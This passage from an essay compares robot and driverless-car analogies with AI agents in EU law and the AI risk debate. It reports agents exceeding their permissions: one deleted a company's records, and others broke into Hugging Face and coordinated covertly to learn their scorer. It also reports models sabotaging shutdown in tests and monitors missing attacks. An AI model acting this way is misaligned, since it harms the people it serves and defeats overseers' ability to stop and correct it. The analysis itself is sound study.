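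The amount of computation used to train a model is only a rough guide to what it can do, and it gets rougher as developers learn to train better models with less. The Commission can therefore also designate a model on other grounds, including its autonomy and the tools it can use, which both fit agents well.

### Where agents fit now

The Act has no separate category for agents, but its definition of an AI system covers them. The definition requires some autonomy and outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments", so a system doesn't need a body to qualify. The developer of an agent's underlying model has the duties just described, which have applied since August 2025, while the rules for the finished agent depend mostly on its purpose.

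| The agent's job | On the high-risk list? | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking job applicants | Yes | It unfairly rejects good candidates |
| Assessing whether people can repay a loan | Yes | It refuses loans for bad reasons |
| Repairing code, with access to live data | No | It deletes a company's records |
| Reducing a company's cloud bill | No | It removes the only backups |

The last two agents could bankrupt a business because of the permissions they hold, but the list classifies systems by purpose. The high-risk requirements would therefore not have protected PocketOS even if they had been in force.

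An agent's purpose can also change from one request to the next. Suppose a company buys an AI assistant to manage email and calendars, and a manager asks it to pick the five best of 80 job applicants. Because hiring is on the high-risk list, that request may give the company duties that only the assistant's seller could realistically fulfil. The seller could reduce the problem by building the assistant to decline such tasks or to warn the manager first.

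Ning and Ding similarly object that the Act relies on a system's intended use when it enters the market, although systems later take on roles their designers did not foresee. They suggest reassessing a system after major updates or a set period, such as 12 months. That may be often enough for a companion robot, but not for an office assistant that can start sorting job applications at any moment.

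The high-risk requirements at the centre of the 2021 proposal do not apply yet, although the rules for general-purpose models, which lawmakers added late, are already in force. Amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendments also banned apps that create fake nude images of people, but kept the division between models and purposes.

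Once those requirements apply, makers of high-risk systems will have to design them so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias. These duties clearly draw on older debates about automated machines. Adding an approval button will not be enough to meet them, given how many dangerous commands the testers of Claude Code approved.

### Robots or product law?

The picture of a robot clearly affected the 2017 resolution. Its physical requirement and numbered register both assume that AI comes in separate, lasting machines, and the electronic person would have been one of those machines with its own fund. But lawmakers enacted none of these ideas. The AI Act fitted language models badly in its reliance on intended purpose, which did not come from the picture of a robot.

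The Commission's 2021 proposal would probably have been much the same if its officials had never pictured a robot. The EU had regulated products in this way since the 1980s, including many that look nothing like a robot, and it applied the same approach to medical software. The proposal covered software for lending and hiring from the start. Its list of Parliament's earlier work on AI began with the resolutions of October 2020 and omitted the one from 2017. The proposal also suited most of the AI on sale at the time, which did one job.

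The picture of a robot may still have influenced the law indirectly. A robot is a product, so someone who pictures AI as a robot will naturally think of product law. This fits Maas's account, in which an analogy affects the remedies that policymakers consider. Someone who pictured AI as an office worker might have thought first of an employer's duty to supervise, which depends less on knowing every task in advance.

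The 2017 resolution may also have drawn attention to the subject. Delvaux told Delcker that she proposed electronic personhood mainly to start a public debate. Three months after the vote, the Commission announced plans on product liability, product safety and the certification of self-driving cars, which the National Law Review describes as a response to the resolution. But the Commission was interested in regulating robots before Parliament voted, since it had paid for the RoboLaw research that Delvaux relied on.

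## Have robots and self-driving cars misled arguments about AI risk?

Thinking of AI as robots or self-driving cars has misled people on both sides of the argument about AI risk. People who play down the danger have assumed that somebody can unplug an agent like a factory machine, or that agents will take decades to spread, as driverless cars have. People who warn of the danger often explain it with the example of a single robot with a single goal, which illustrates a sound logical point but poorly describes the agents people use now.

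### Can somebody just pull the plug?

In September 2026 President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax" and said that robots would not be taking over (Nair, 2026, *'Robots Will Not Be Taking Over'*). Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) quotes him on what would happen if a robot misbehaved: "We'll have a little gear. Boom. 'I really don't like that robot.'" More careful people have had the same thought. *Un-unpluggability* recounts a meeting at Britain's Foreign Office where officials asked whether they could just unplug an AI system if it became too dangerous.

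Stopping a robot looks simple because one button stops the whole machine, but somebody still has to press it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston, where an escalator caught a man's shirt and tightened it around his throat. For more than twenty minutes, riders passed a marked stop button without pressing it, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes.

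Stopping a machine can also do harm. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* mentions 20 driverless Cruise taxis that lost contact with their control centre, stopped, and caused a huge traffic jam.

An agent has no single stop button. Suppose an online shop runs 200 copies of an agent that answers customers and issues refunds. The copies run on servers rented from a cloud company and send their text to a model on the developer's servers. One morning they start refunding people who never bought anything. Perez lists six places where such a system could be halted, and four of them matter most here.

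| What somebody shuts off | Who can do it | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | The developer | Refunds that the model has already requested |
| Access to the payment system | The shop | The agents, which may look for another way to pay |
| The rented servers | The shop or the cloud company | The model, and any copies that somebody restarts elsewhere |
| The electricity | The data centre or the power company | Payments already sent, with the records of them perhaps lost |

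None of these gets the money back. But the strongest argument for the off switch doesn't depend on the agent being in one place. Perez points out that a model's text has no effect until an ordinary program acts on it, so revoking a password or closing an account works whatever the model writes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) agrees that disconnecting a model is an effective safeguard in many settings, if people notice the danger in time, can reach all the parts involved, and don't cause greater harm by stopping them.

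In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and Fable 5 did not return worldwide until 1 July. A provider can evidently shut down a model on servers it controls, although Anthropic had to cut off every user to exclude some.

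Other companies may also run a developer's model. *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* notes that Microsoft ran its own service for OpenAI's GPT-4, so stopping every copy would have needed both companies. It also describes how Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 and accidentally turned it back on a week later. A developer can't stop copies that people have downloaded. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as fairly straightforward inside data centres but questions whether anyone could shut down a system running on many home computers.

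Shutting down an agent also requires knowing who runs it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face blocked them and reported the attack to the police before it knew whose they were, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). OpenAI took another four days to trace the attack to its own agents. The company now requires its staff to pause suspicious activity within 30 minutes unless they find it was a false alarm, Axios reports. This depends on a monitor noticing the activity. When Anthropic ran its own monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks, it missed 20 of them in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten.

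Real incidents suggest that people seldom stop a harmful system. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept, nobody stopped the system. In 506 of the 632 cases where a stop was possible but didn't happen, the main thing missing was legal authority. For agents and for machines that caused physical harm, however, the main thing missing was usually the technical means to stop them.

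So the off-switch argument holds for many agents, but for a different reason. People can stop them because they depend on servers and passwords that somebody controls. The argument fails for downloaded models on computers that nobody has listed. A deployer can prepare by deciding who may revoke which password. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a system in which revoking an agent's credentials also cuts off any other agents it has passed work to. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) thinks existing law suits self-driving cars, robots and drones reasonably well, but that software people can copy without limit calls for separate rules.

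### Will agents spread as slowly as driverless cars?

Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025, makes the best case that AI will change the economy slowly. Self-driving cars are one of its main examples. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A new AI method affects the economy only after companies have built products with it and people have changed how they work.
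2. Where mistakes are costly, developers can't let a system learn by making lots of them. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars needed more than two decades of cautious testing on roads.
3. Organisations are slow to change as well. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines.
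4. The economic effects of AI will therefore take decades, even if the methods improve quickly.

In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan adds that AI has finished learning from the internet and now "needs to learn by doing", again using self-driving cars as the example.

The essay also cites a tool from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to predict sepsis partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

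Those figures are now old. By June 2026, according to Perez, Anthropic's models were part of a service with hundreds of millions of users. People had also registered 2.6 million agents on Moltbook in its first weeks. Neither number measures how much work agents do, and the essay is right that trying a tool is different from relying on it. But agents can spread faster than driverless cars, since no carmaker could put 2.6 million cars on the road in a few weeks.

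Self-driving cars spread slowly because their mistakes can kill, regulators must approve them, and somebody has to build each vehicle. None of this applies to an agent that fixes bugs in a test copy of a program. If it writes a bad line, a test fails and it tries again. The comparison with cars is therefore a poor guide to how fast agents will spread in programming, marketing or office administration, but a much better one for medicine or aviation, where regulators must approve new equipment. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, accepts that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical fields but argues that they understate its overall impact.

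It can be hard to tell in advance which uses are safety-critical. In 2023 IEEE Spectrum contrasted a language model that "may give you nonsense" with a self-driving car that "can kill you". An agent with access to a company's live records is somewhere in between. PocketOS didn't need anyone's permission to use one, and its customers were left with no record of their bookings. The slow spread of AI in safety-critical work protects people only if someone recognises the danger beforehand and can refuse permission.

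Narayanan and Kapoor have since restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but see a growing gap between its performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. They still think human and organisational change will set the pace.

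But their use of the car example has changed. The 2025 essay attributed the slow progress of self-driving cars to the need for safety. In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues cited resistance to these cars "despite their being safer than humans" as an example of people defending the status quo for its own sake. If they are right, part of the delay came from politics rather than technical difficulty. Opponents can keep driverless taxis out of a city by lobbying the officials who license them, but would find it much harder to stop an office worker from installing an agent.

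### Which jobs did people expect machines to take?

In 2017 the European Parliament forecast that automation would mostly affect lower-skilled manual work. Many others expected the same, with good reason. Machines had been replacing physical labor since the steam engine, robots already welded car bodies, and driving looked like the next routine job to be automated.

Some people worried about professionals' jobs instead. IEEE Spectrum describes fears in the early 2010s that IBM's Watson, a question-answering system, would cause massive job losses, especially in medicine. Some AI experts said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. The predicted job losses didn't happen, so it would be wrong to replace the old forecast with a simple rule that office jobs go first.

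In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec had already observed that it is easier to make a computer do well on an intelligence test than to give it a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move, which suggested that manual work might be the harder kind to automate. Language models widened this gap because they learn from text that people have already written, whereas a robot has to gather much of its experience by moving around, which is slow and sometimes breaks things. The long development of self-driving cars is good evidence that physical skills are hard to automate. Anyone who cites those cars to show that AI spreads slowly should therefore also doubt that drivers will be the first to lose their jobs.

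The Knight First Amendment Institute essay reports that copywriters and translators had already seen substantial job losses by 2025. This is fairly strong evidence, because the essay generally argues that AI's effects will be gradual. Both jobs produce text, and many clients will accept slightly worse text if it costs much less. The essay reports that studies of other professionals usually found modest benefits, with AI helping people rather than replacing them.

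A job can be exposed to AI, meaning that AI can do many of its tasks, without disappearing. Anthropic's non-technical staff still had jobs in 2026, even though their agents produced more than they could comfortably read. However, an AI company is not a typical employer.

The forecast that manual jobs would be automated first fails for language model agents. How likely they are to automate a job depends less on whether it is routine or low-skilled than on whether it can be done on a computer and how serious a mistake would be. The forecast may still come true in warehouses if robots improve. But a government that acted on it in 2017 might have retrained warehouse workers as translators, whose work is more exposed to language models.

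### Can a scale made for cars grade agents?

Engineers grade self-driving cars on a scale published by SAE International, a professional association:

- Level 0: the driver does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency.
- Level 1: the car helps with either steering or speed.
- Level 2: the car handles both, but the driver must watch the road all the time.
- Level 3: the car drives itself in certain conditions, and the driver must take over when it asks.
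- Level 4: the car drives itself in certain conditions and can come to a safe stop without help.
- Level 5: the car can drive itself wherever a person could.

A Level 4 rating means little without the "certain conditions" it applies to, which might be the mapped streets of one city, below a set speed and without snow. A shuttle that circles a university campus and a taxi that crosses Los Angeles could both be Level 4.

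Perez cites a similar scale for agents, which Reuth Mirsky published in 2025. It runs from L0, "no autonomy", to L5, "full autonomy". At the low end, a tool only proposes actions for a person to approve. Further up, agents carry out well-defined parts of a task or hand control back when something unexpected happens. At the top, they run continuously and a person can only override them. Such a scale gives people a common vocabulary. Perez uses it to explain that *The Law of Stop* is mainly about agents near the top, which a person oversees only occasionally, if at all.

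People go wrong when they use the level of automation as a measure of risk. An agent with an open-ended task has no fixed operating conditions unless somebody writes them down as permissions. It can hand control back in unexpected situations only if it can tell that they are unexpected. A car can detect snow or the edge of its map and ask the driver to take over. But when the agent at PocketOS found a token meant for a different job, nothing indicated that it should stop and ask.

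A higher level of autonomy doesn't always mean more danger, either. An agent that sorts copies of someone's holiday photos without supervision would be near the top of the scale but could do hardly any damage, while one that proposes bank transfers for a busy manager to approve would be near the bottom but could ruin the company. The manager's approval might not prevent this, since professional testers in Anthropic's trial approved 86% of the dangerous commands. If a law required a licence for agents above a certain level, deployers could avoid it by adding an approval button, which could lower the agent's level without making it any safer.

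The scale works if a level describes one job under stated permissions. A shop could reasonably say that its agent is equivalent to Level 4 when it refunds up to $50 to customers with a valid receipt and passes every other case to a person. The shop couldn't give the underlying model a single level, because another company might connect the same model to its payroll. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales avoid part of this problem by scoring autonomy separately from generality and from the ability to affect the world.

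### The robot that fetches the coffee

People who warn of AI risk have also used robots in their arguments. The best-known example comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In it, somebody tells a robot to fetch the coffee. The robot can't do that if it is switched off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

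Russell's proposed remedy is to keep the machine uncertain about what people want. He and several colleagues modeled this mathematically in 2017 as the "off-switch game". Suppose a robot can take an action that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. The robot's objective is to do whatever is best for the owner, who knows which case it is.

- If the robot disables the switch and acts, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2.
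- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it leaves the switch alone, the owner allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10, or 6.

The uncertain robot does best by leaving the switch alone. A robot that is certain the action is worth 10 expects to gain nothing from the owner's judgment, so if there is any chance that the owner will press the switch by mistake, the robot does better by disabling the switch. The coffee robot is in this position because it has no doubts about its fixed goal. Making the robot uncertain has limits as a remedy, since it assumes that the owner usually judges well.

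Some critics in the AI risk debate complain that examples and analogies too often replace evidence. Someone who compares AI to a wolf cub could just as well have chosen a puppy, and the choice affects how worried the audience feels without telling them anything about AI. Sinha (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* about the language used by both people alarmed by AI and people hopeful about it, arguing that bad metaphors misdirect public concern and derail policy.

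The usual reply is that the coffee robot illustrates a logical point and isn't a prediction. Many people believe that a machine would resist being switched off only if somebody had given it a survival instinct. One possible counterexample is enough to refute that belief, however unrealistic the robot may be. This reply is right about Russell's example, because the arithmetic supports the argument even without the robot, whereas the other comparison has no argument without the wolf cub. But a counterexample shows only that a machine can resist being switched off without being given a survival instinct, and researchers have to test real models to find out how often that happens.

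The tests partly support Russell. Perez describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues with 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their task, in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Most models resisted more often when that instruction was in the deployer's standing instructions than in the user's message.

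These situations were artificial, however, and models often suspect they are being tested. In another study, which used realistic, harmless scenarios, models resisted shutdown in about 16% of cases, one of the lowest rates of any misbehaviour measured.

The coffee robot also draws attention away from more ordinary failures. The agent in the *Agents of Chaos* study that mistook a stranger for its owner had the opposite fault. It shut itself down and deleted its own files when the stranger told it to. Other agents drift, taking one reasonable-looking step after another until they break a rule. Drift may be easier to catch than open defiance. In one study, a simple monitor detected about 95% of violations in advance, by an average of nearly four steps.

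The coffee robot thought experiment did capture how the agent that attacked Hugging Face could do harm without malice. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, says the agent had not "gone rogue" but had cheated to complete the task it was given.

But the early reports, like the thought experiment, described a single agent. Investigators later found that about 1,200 agents were involved. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a message board of their own. 700 of the agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the program that scored them worked. Cutting off the message board might have broken up the group, but someone who pictured one robot with one off switch would have had no reason to look for a message board.
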